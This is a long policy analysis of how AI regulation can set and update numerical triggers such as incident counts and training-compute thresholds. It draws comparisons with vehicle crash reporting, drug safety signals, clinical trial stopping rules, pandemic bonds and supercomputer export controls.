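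Usage can change very quickly. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that Meta's Muse, a system for AI agents, passed four million users soon after its release in September. A regulator that divided this year's incidents by last year's usage would badly overstate the incident rate. The developer usually holds the usage figures and can lower its rate by adding millions of hours of easy work. The rule should therefore divide incidents by hours of similar use, such as hours when an agent has live internet access, and give someone outside the company the right to check the figures.

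Better reporting can make danger seem to grow. According to Matias and Zhang, other developers quickly found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents after OpenAI's disclosure. A monthly count of reports would have jumped, even though some of the events were months old. Drug regulators have the same problem because reports of adverse reactions tend to rise when a medicine is in the news.

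One check is to compare reports of minor incidents with counts of events that are hard to hide, such as deaths or break-ins that the victim detects. If minor reports triple while the other counts stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation for the increase. An auditor can also search a random sample of a company's logs. If the sample contains 40 incidents and the company reported only 10 of them, the true total is probably about four times the reported one.

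The consequence of a trigger also affects what companies report. If a company must stop offering its product after five incident reports, its staff have a strong reason to classify the fifth incident as something else. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that searches less has fewer deadlines. The penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers. A drafter who wants honest counts needs to make the consequences of hiding an incident worse than those of reporting it.

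### Automated vehicle crashes

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. The order set no number of crashes at which NHTSA had to act, so officials decided when a pattern deserved an investigation.

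NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving automated driving systems, 62 of them in Waymo's vehicles. NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare companies. The data didn't include how many miles each company's cars had driven with the system on. Tesla's cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while many other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained.

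A report can also omit the most important part of an incident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. It later agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

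A count of crashes would have been correct despite the omission, because Cruise reported the one crash that occurred. But the missing detail distinguished an accident that another driver started from a dangerous decision by Cruise's software. A rule triggered by incident counts needs a way to check reports, at least those of severe incidents, against video, logs or the victim's account.

In June 2025, NHTSA loosened the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. Companies no longer had to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, or automated driving crashes that caused less than $1,000 of property damage and met none of the more serious criteria. Manufacturers had complained about the burden, and dropping minor crashes lets officials concentrate on serious ones.

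The change also means that totals from before and after June 2025 are not comparable. If a law had required extra testing after 100 reported crashes in a year, the new rule could have ended that requirement without making any car safer. Whoever changes the reporting rules should have to recalculate the threshold at the same time, using a period for which both the old and new counts are available.

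## What drug and vaccine regulation shows about acting on incomplete data

Drug regulators have worked for decades with the kind of incomplete reports that AI regulators are only starting to collect. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, but they miss most cases, and often nobody knows how many people took the drug. Regulators still have to decide when the reports justify a warning or a withdrawal.

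### Signals in adverse reaction reports

Trials before approval often include a few thousand people, too few to reveal a reaction that affects one patient in 20,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale. The European database received almost 1.8 million in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

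To find patterns in so many reports, analysts look for reactions that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose a database holds these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 6 | 594 | 600 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 199,500 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share for the new drug by the share for all the others:

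PRR = (6 / 600) / (500 / 200,000) = 1% / 0.25% = 4

Under a common rule, a drug and a reaction form a signal if the ratio is at least 2, chi-squared is at least 4 and there are at least three reports. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. About 1.5 reports of liver failure would be expected among the 600, and chi-squared is about 13, so the new drug passes all three tests. Two reports out of 200 would give the same ratio of 4 but fail the minimum count. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* adds a fourth condition, that the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio must lie above 1. In this example it runs from about 1.8 to 8.9.

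The ratio can be calculated without knowing the number of users, which is useful when only the manufacturer has that figure. An AI regulator could likewise compare models by the share of reports about each one that involve deception. But unrelated reports can also change the ratio. Suppose a news story prompts 600 more people to report nausea from the new drug. Liver failure now accounts for 6 of 1,200 reports, the ratio falls to 2 and chi-squared to about 3, and the signal disappears although the drug is no safer. A manufacturer could in principle cause this deliberately by encouraging reports of trivial reactions.

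Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of studies from several countries found that a median of about 94 percent of adverse drug reactions go unreported. If people reported 6 percent of the cases of each reaction to every drug, the ratio would stay the same, but it would take about 50 real cases to produce the minimum of three reports.

Reporting rates also vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 percent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national program. At one Australian center, staff had reported 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions. To estimate the true number of cases, a regulator would have to multiply the Canadian reports by about 25 and the Australian reports by about 1.4, so no single factor can correct for underreporting everywhere.

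Because the data are this poor, a signal only starts a human review. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* quotes the standard international definition, which requires evidence "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". Reviewers then read the individual reports, look for other explanations and check other data before anyone considers changing a label or withdrawing a drug.

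### How many signals prove real

Most signals are dropped during this review. In 2025, EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals, and the European committee on drug safety assessed 60 confirmed ones, 33 from EMA and 27 from national regulators. About one in 36 of EMA's potential signals therefore reached the committee, although some of those 33 may have begun the year before.

By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to new information for patients and doctors, and 12 had required only routine monitoring. Another 21 were still under assessment. The remaining one led to a formal review of the product.

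A trial of the same approach on British primary care records had a similar result. Reviewers closed more than 400 of about 500 statistical signals at the first check, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*.

A false alarm rate above 90 percent is tolerable here because each false alarm takes up only some of an expert's time. The same rate would be unacceptable if regulators took a medicine off the market after every signal.

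Manufacturers contributed little to the European system. Under a pilot program that began in 2018, companies searched the database for signals about their own drugs and notified regulators of what they found. By December 2025 they had sent 61 notices. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The European Union has now ended the program. The companies may have found mostly what regulators already knew, or they may not have looked very hard.

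*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) studied 603 signals that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made public between 2008 and 2019. The FDA had resolved 68.5 percent of them by December 2021 (Physician's Weekly, 2022), and it took regulatory action on 78 percent of those resolved. Although this rate looks much better than EMA's, the two are not comparable because the FDA had already chosen which signals to publish.

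Regulatory action also doesn't prove that a danger was real. *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* (Schneider, 2022) reports that published studies supported only about a third of the FDA safety actions examined, and public assessments from Sentinel, the agency's system for studying health records, supported none. The researchers concluded that the FDA was either relying on unpublished evidence or not investigating signals thoroughly enough.

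Follow-up is even rarer outside the agencies. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) collected 56 suspected new reactions that researchers had published after searching these databases. They found no later study confirming any of the reactions, and for one of them a later study had found no association. Anyone with access to a public database can quickly run hundreds of comparisons, and some will cross the threshold by chance. A provision that lets outsiders raise alarms should also fund someone to check them.

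### RotaShield

The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in young children, on 31 August 1998. In the trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 in the control group developed intussusception, an obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the package insert listed the condition and government advisers recommended watching for it.

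By 7 July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimates how many cases chance alone would produce. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, and before the vaccine, about 51 infants in every 100,000 went to hospital with the condition each year. The expected number in the week after a dose was therefore:

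1,500,000 × (1 / 52) × (51 / 100,000) ≈ 15

Among infants vaccinated before June, only 11 of the reported cases began within a week of a dose. A threshold of "more cases than expected" would not have been met.

But CDC staff knew that the reports were incomplete. If doctors had reported less than about three-quarters of the cases, the true number was above 15. The timing was also suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants became ill within a week of a dose, although parents and doctors may be more likely to report an illness that soon follows vaccination.

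Two other studies used hospital records instead of voluntary reports. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, after adjusting for age. Only one case occurred in that week, so the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. The rate in Minnesota was similar, at 292 cases per 100,000 infant-years compared with 314 at Kaiser. Neither study had enough cases to establish that the vaccine was responsible.

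*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* reports that the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine on 16 July. The agency expected more data within months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause until November would leave few American children exposed to the virus. Studies completed by October pointed to a real association between the vaccine and intussusception. The CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

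The decision depended on the harm a pause would cause as well as on the evidence of harm from the vaccine. Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States but an estimated 600,000 worldwide. Officials in a country where rotavirus was a leading cause of death could reasonably have read the same reports and continued vaccinating.

The temporary suspension in this case is a useful model for drafters. It required less proof than a permanent withdrawal would have, and it came with a deadline for better evidence. A law could similarly let an agency pause a product for a few months when independent sources agree, even if none of them is conclusive.

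### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Researchers running a clinical trial often check the data before the end, so that they can stop if the treatment clearly works or does harm. Each check adds a chance of error. Suppose they stop and declare success whenever the result would occur less than 5 percent of the time with a useless treatment. With one look at the data, a useless treatment has a 5 percent chance of passing. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance is about 14 percent, and with ten it is about 19 percent. (Five unrelated tests would give 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent. The true figure is lower because each look includes the patients from the earlier ones.)

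Statisticians solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single analysis would need, so that the chance of a false positive over the whole trial stays at 5 percent. The table shows two standard boundaries for five looks, one published by Pocock in 1977 and the other by O'Brien and Fleming in 1979. The trial can stop at a look if the chance that a useless treatment would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed is below the figure shown.

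| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop a trial early than O'Brien and Fleming's, which makes early stopping very hard but leaves the final test almost as easy to pass as in a trial whose data are analyzed only once. Many researchers prefer O'Brien and Fleming's boundary because early results come from few patients, and a trial that stops on an unusually good early result tends to exaggerate the benefit.

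The researchers fix the boundary before they see any results, since anyone choosing it afterward could set it just below the number already reached. In large trials, an independent board applies it. The board sees how each group of patients is doing, while the company paying for the trial and the doctors treating the patients normally don't. Its members can consider side effects or results from another trial, so crossing the boundary leads to a recommendation instead of automatically ending the trial.

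An agency that compares an incident count with a threshold every month needs a stricter threshold than one that checks only once, because random variation has more chances to push the count over it. Similarly, a developer can get its model to score below the danger level by repeating a noisy capability evaluation enough times. The provision should state beforehand how many tests count and how to combine them.

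### Accelerated approval

Regulators can also grant permission based on incomplete data. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious conditions based on their effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For a cancer drug, this may be tumor shrinkage. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients actually benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they don't.

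Liu and colleagues followed 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). The FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval, 22 percent had left the market, and trials of the other 15 percent were still running. At least nine drugs therefore gained regular approval without showing a clinical benefit by the researchers' measure.

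An FDA spokesperson replied that "the overwhelming majority of products have shown clinical benefit", according to BioSpace's *AACR*. The two sides probably disagree more about what counts as a benefit than about the trial results. Liu and colleagues looked for longer survival or better quality of life. The FDA often accepts a delay in the cancer's growth, which is a surrogate for both.

Better evidence rarely replaces the second proxy later. Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025) examined 77 confirmatory trials in *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*. They found that 32 percent had shown longer survival by the time the FDA converted the drug to regular approval, and another 9 percent did over a median of five more years. Once a company has regular approval, it has little reason to pay for a trial that could only hurt sales, and the FDA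 has less power to demand one.

Some patients still gained a great deal from early access. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that older Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance program, gained 76,164 years of life from drugs the FDA approved this way for 90 uses. Three of those approvals accounted for 68.4 percent of the gain. Only 45.3 percent of patients received a drug for a use in which it was shown to prolong life. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

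A stricter threshold might have delayed every drug, including the three successes. It is better to improve the second stage, when confirmatory trials are completed and drugs that fail are withdrawn, because the first stage will inevitably let some of those drugs through. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest, so a late trial is a warning sign. The average time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the period Liu and colleagues studied. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has also had the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

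A rule that lets a company sell a product based on a proxy could also make that permission expire unless the company produces direct evidence by a stated date, so that delay costs the company money.

### The 2009 pandemic contracts

Before 2009, several European governments had signed dormant contracts with vaccine manufacturers. The contracts would take effect when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared phase 6, the highest level on its scale for influenza pandemics. They guaranteed governments a place in the queue for vaccines and gave manufacturers a clear signal to start production.

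WHO's pandemic phases measured how far a virus had spread. WHO could declare phase 6 once a new influenza virus was causing sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another. It did so for H1N1 swine flu on 11 June 2009, while describing the pandemic as moderate in severity. Most people who caught the virus recovered without treatment.

The trigger was accurate, since the virus had spread around the world, but governments were buying protection against a severe disease, and this one was milder than they had planned for. Many ended up with far more vaccine than their citizens wanted. France ordered 94 million doses and canceled 50 million in January 2010. Governments had also planned for two doses per person, and one proved to be enough for most people, which added to the surplus.

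Adding a severity test to the contracts might have delayed the doses until the worst was over. Estimating what share of infected people die takes weeks or months, because mild cases go uncounted at first, and producing the vaccine then takes months more. Governments would have done better to start production when the virus spread and keep the right to cancel later deliveries if the disease turned out to be mild.

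The contracts also relied on a scale that WHO had designed to help countries plan. In 2013 WHO issued new guidance that separated its global phases from national decisions and told governments to act on their own assessment of the risk. Anyone who borrows a measure from another body should check what it was designed to measure and decide what happens to the provision if that body changes the measure.

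### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank created its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when money to contain the disease had arrived slowly. In 2017 it sold bonds and similar contracts that provided up to $425 million of insurance for the world's poorest countries. Investors received regular payments, partly funded by donors' premiums, and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these:

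| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Cases | A rolling total of 250 or more |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank |
| Confirmation | More than 20 percent of cases confirmed |
| Spread | More than one country, with at least 20 deaths in each |
| Growth | Exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries |

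An outbreak had to meet every condition. If each of six conditions had an independent 90 percent chance of being met in time during a real emergency, all six would be met in only 53 percent of emergencies (0.9^6). Adding conditions protected investors from false alarms and kept premiums down, but it also made real emergencies more likely to be missed.

An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 became the second largest on record. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing because the disease had not met the requirement for spread across borders, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020). Yet the money would help most in containing an outbreak before it crosses a border. The campaign group also cites a study by Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics, which found that only two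 of 60 past outbreaks would have triggered a payment.

The facility also had a separate cash fund, which paid out at the discretion of a committee of donors and could transfer money within days of a decision. It paid $61.4 million for this outbreak and an earlier one in the same country, and was therefore the only part of the facility that helped against Ebola.

Covid-19 met the conditions, but slowly. If the 12 weeks ran from 31 December 2019, when WHO first learned of the outbreak, no payment was possible until late March. On 9 April 2020 AIR Worldwide, the company that calculated the trigger, announced that the outbreak had still not met the growth condition. More than 100,000 people had died by the time Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger* reported the decision. A week later AIR found that growth had met the condition in the week starting 31 March. It could not have announced this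 much sooner, because the formula also needed data from the following week.

The World Bank allocated $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, to 64 countries on 27 April and had transferred all of it by the end of September. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums. The Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the trigger was met, or 0.62 percent of the world total. That is fair evidence that the money came early in their epidemics, but the trigger relied on surveillance in the places least able to pay for it, and a country that does few tests will report few cases however many people are sick.

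The economist Larry Summers dismissed the World Bank's pandemic insurance in a private email as "like me insuring my toaster", according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). He meant that it was too complicated and unnecessary. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blames the complex conditions but argues that the Bank should have tried again with better ones. The Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

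Simpler conditions would have triggered payment sooner, but investors would have demanded higher premiums for the greater risk. Donors who wanted fast, frequent payments for small outbreaks would probably have done better to put the premium money into the cash fund. Insurance makes more sense for a rare disaster too large for the fund, and it could pay in stages, with a first installment when an outbreak is confirmed and the rest as it grows.

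### Clozapine

Clozapine helps some people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. After its approval in 1989, American pharmacies could normally dispense it only if the patient had a recent blood test. Later, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enroll in a national program, and patients' blood counts had to be reported to it.

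A missing result could therefore stop treatment, just as a bad one could. This gave people a reason to test, but the people who lost the medicine were severely ill patients, who might have missed a test because of their illness or because they lived far from a laboratory. Patients and caregivers told the FDA that the program sometimes kept people from getting the drug.

The FDA reviewed the program using 20 years of published research, reports of adverse reactions and studies of patients' records. It found that the risk was greatest in the first months of treatment and never reached zero. But doctors understood the danger much better than they had in 1989. In November 2024 the agency's outside advisers generally agreed that blood tests should continue but that the reporting was no longer necessary.

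On 24 February 2025, FDA stopped expecting anyone to report blood counts before clozapine was dispensed (*Information on Clozapine*, 2025). It formally removed the reporting program on 13 June. FDA (2025) still recommends that doctors test patients on the same schedule, and the drug keeps its strongest type of warning. Pharmacists can now supply clozapine when a count is missing, though a doctor may still stop treatment if a count is low.

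The FDA needed to show only that the benefits of compulsory reporting for clozapine no longer justified the burden on patients, not that the drug had become safe. It has stronger evidence about the drug's risk than about how doctors will act next, because most of the data come from years when a patient without a test could lose access to treatment.

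## Setting the threshold number and keeping it current

A drafter has to choose the threshold number and also decide how it will change. A compute threshold for AI models can go out of date in two years, and regulators can be slow to change a rule. The FDA took about 35 years to drop its requirement that access to clozapine depend on a patient's blood count.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

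The best number is the one that makes errors cost least in total:

total cost = (false alarms × cost of each) + (misses × cost of each)

The cost of a false alarm is what the developer of a harmless model loses by complying with the duty, while the cost of a miss is the harm that the duty would have prevented. That is usually much less than the whole harm. If an accident would cost $1 billion and a reporting duty makes it two percentage points less likely, each miss costs $20 million on average.

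Suppose developers will release 100 models next year, 10 of them dangerous. The figures in this table are invented, and the last three columns give total cost in millions of dollars.

| Threshold (FLOP) | False alarms | Misses | False alarm $1m, miss $20m | False alarm $1m, miss $100m | False alarm $10m, miss $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 75 | 0 | 75 | **75** | 750 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 50 | 1 | 70 | 150 | 520 |
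| 10^25 | 25 | 2 | **65** | 225 | 290 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 510 | 200 |
| 10^26 | 3 | 8 | 163 | 803 | **190** |

The models are the same in every column, yet the best thresholds differ by a factor of 100. The last column could describe a forced pause of several weeks that prevents no more harm than a report would. A pause would probably prevent more, and if it prevented $100 million of harm per dangerous model, the best threshold would again be 10^25.

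The choice depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 3 × 10^25 to 10^25 adds 15 false alarms and removes three misses, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it again to 3 × 10^24 adds 25 false alarms and removes one miss, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 25 times as bad. So 10^25 is best for any ratio between 5 and 25, and a drafter doesn't need to know whether the ratio is 8 or 20.

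The number of misses is harder to estimate because nobody routinely tests the models below a threshold, but a regulator could test a random sample of them. A regulator could also reduce the burden of false alarms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would justify a lower threshold than if developers bore the full costs of each false alarm.

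Legislators don't appear to have chosen 10^26 this way. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds no strong technical basis for the existing definitions.

### More models above the line

In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP. That October, outside analysts thought only a few models had done so, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The research group Epoch AI projected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

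By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26.

The count for 2026 is uncertain because most developers keep their training compute secret. Anthropic's December disclosure suggests that outsiders' estimates for 10^26 have been too high, at least for its own models. The forecasts could still come true a few years late, because they depend mainly on growth in spending.

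The Center for Data Innovation considers the rising number of covered models a failure, because a definition meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. Risk frameworks, audits and reports would then burden developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. If the 2025 model was capable enough to deserve scrutiny, so is the later one, and a law that covers 200 such models is working as intended.

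The complaint is stronger if experience shows that models of this ability are harmless, or if society has learned to defend itself against them. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expect this to happen with some large systems, and the duties that apply to those systems should then end. An agency that can read 10 safety reports carefully may also be unable to read 200.

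### Equal ability from less compute

Better algorithms cause the opposite error. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed halves three times in two years, so an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would then take 1.25 × 10^25.

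| Halving time | Compute needed after two years for what took 10^26 | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| 16 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 53 months |

The slowest rate comes from the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It matches a 2020 estimate by OpenAI researchers for image recognition, so it is a poor guide to current language models. Bengio and colleagues estimate a factor of 2.5 a year, which implies halving about every nine months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues compared models across many tests and found a somewhat faster rate than earlier work had.

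If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the executive order introduced that threshold, would take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations by December 2026. That is below the European threshold of 10^25.

Rising spending and better algorithms therefore seem to call for opposite changes to the threshold. A legislature that wants to cover only the few most advanced models should raise it as training runs grow, while one that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it as algorithms improve. SB 53 mixes the two aims, since it defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, but its review clause calls for a definition that fits models "at the frontier".

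A legislature can't keep lowering the threshold forever, because eventually too many people will have enough computers to cross it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this as mainly a problem for international agreements, which must also find hidden data centers. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

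10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of capacity with 16-bit numbers perform 10^25 operations in about a month. A site with 1,000 would take about ten months and might escape notice. Domestic regulators have other ways to find developers, such as company accounts and the records of firms that rent out chips, so a domestic law can probably use a lower threshold than a treaty can.

### Supercomputer export controls

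The United States has a much longer record of revising a performance threshold. From the Cold War onward, it restricted exports of fast computers that could help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. By the early 1990s officials were rating each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. They set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS and raised it to 1,500 in 1994.

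In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. The third tier included about 50 countries, among them China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Companies needed a license to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military users there and above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users. The government then raised the civilian limit five times.

| Date of announcement | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
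|---|---|
| October 1995 (in force from January 1996) | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, doubling on average every 15 months. It stayed the same for the first three and a half years, and then the government changed it five times in 30 months. In 1999 Apple advertised that its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was subject to the controls.

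Congress slowed the process of raising the threshold with a 1997 law, passed after American companies had sold computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licenses. The law required exporters to notify the government of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries. The president could raise that number only by sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. If computers had sped up at the rate the civilian limit rose, they would have become almost a third faster during that time. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

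The 1996 limits drew on a study by Stanford University researchers, who argued that a workable threshold must be above the performance of computers that are already too common to control and below the performance that important military uses require. If common computers become fast enough for those uses, no threshold can meet both conditions.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 1998 that the study had too little evidence for its claims about which computers were beyond control. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, a GAO report from December 2000, pointed out that buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster more powerful than any single machine that needed a license, and called MTOPS an outdated measure. In 2002, the GAO found that the justification for raising the threshold to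 190,000 MTOPS didn't properly address the military uses of such computers or the effect on national security.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. This measure counts only high-precision calculations, in trillions per second, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which specialized supercomputers used, and by 0.3 for ordinary ones. Two machines that each perform two trillion calculations per second therefore score 1.8 and 0.6. The new limit was 0.75, so only the specialized machine needed a license. The change reduced false alarms without another general increase, but buyers could still build a cluster out of separate purchases. Computers soon outgrew the new limit too, and by the end of 2018 it was 29.

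Officials raised the limits mainly because faster computers had become common, while the calculations needed to design a bomb had not become any harder. Computer makers had pressed for higher limits, reasonably arguing that controlling a machine buyers can get elsewhere loses sales without protecting anyone. But each increase let through computers that were more useful for weapons work than the ones controlled before. Legislators who raise an AI threshold because too many companies have crossed it would be making the same tradeoff and should say so openly.

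### Ways to change the number

The table compares five methods.

| Method | Who changes the number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review (California) | The Legislature, after a department's recommendation | The Legislature may do nothing |
| Delegated act (European Union) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the national governments object | The Commission may wait too long |
| Agency rulemaking | An agency, after publishing a draft and taking comments | It can take a year or more, and companies may sue |
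| Formula in the law | Nobody, once the law is in force | The formula may assume the wrong rate |
| Relative definition | Nobody; coverage moves with the best model | Developers may not know in advance whether it covers them |

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, according to the California State Assembly analysis, the Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature on updating it.

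The California Department of Technology must consider how simple a definition is, whether developers can tell before training that it will cover them, and whether outsiders can check it. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. These criteria favor compute over capability tests. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Public comments closed on 1 June 2026, before the intrusion at Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute. The department can still consider both, since the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

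The European Commission can act faster. Article 51 of the AI Act lets it amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. Parliament and the national governments have three months to object, and they can extend that by another three. But the Commission has not changed the threshold, which is still 10^25.

A formula can update the threshold without anyone having to act. A law could start the threshold at 10^26 and halve it every eight months, with each year's figure published in advance so that developers could plan. After three years the threshold would be 4.4 × 10^24. If the true halving time were 16 months, the right figure would be 2.1 × 10^25, almost five times higher, and the law would cover many models it wasn't meant to cover.

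Another formula ties the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a rule covering every model within a factor of 10 of that run to catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier number than under a fixed threshold. But somebody has to know how large that run was. And if one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^27 FLOP and release every developer whose models all fell below it from its duties, although those models would be no safer than before.

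Relative definitions can compare models by ability instead of compute. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly defines it as models that outperform all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

A rule that covers models within a year of the best one covers very few systems when progress slows. If the best score rises from 60 to 100 in a year, the rule covers any model that scores at least 60. If the best score rises only from 60 to 62, a model has to come close to the top score to be covered. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also point out that a specialized model can be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

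A relative definition also stops covering old models as better ones appear. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, when it may be three years behind the best models. Relative definitions therefore work for studying new and poorly understood systems, but not for duties to control a known danger.

### Objections to letting the number move

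Companies object that they can't plan around a moving threshold. A developer may spend months preparing a training run and then find that the run needs an audit. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at predictable intervals, with set procedures and adequate notice. A rule could also apply each new number only to training that begins at least six months after the number is published, so that a developer would know its duties before spending most of the money. A fixed number offers less certainty than it seems to, because a legislature may rewrite the whole law if it finds the number badly out of date.

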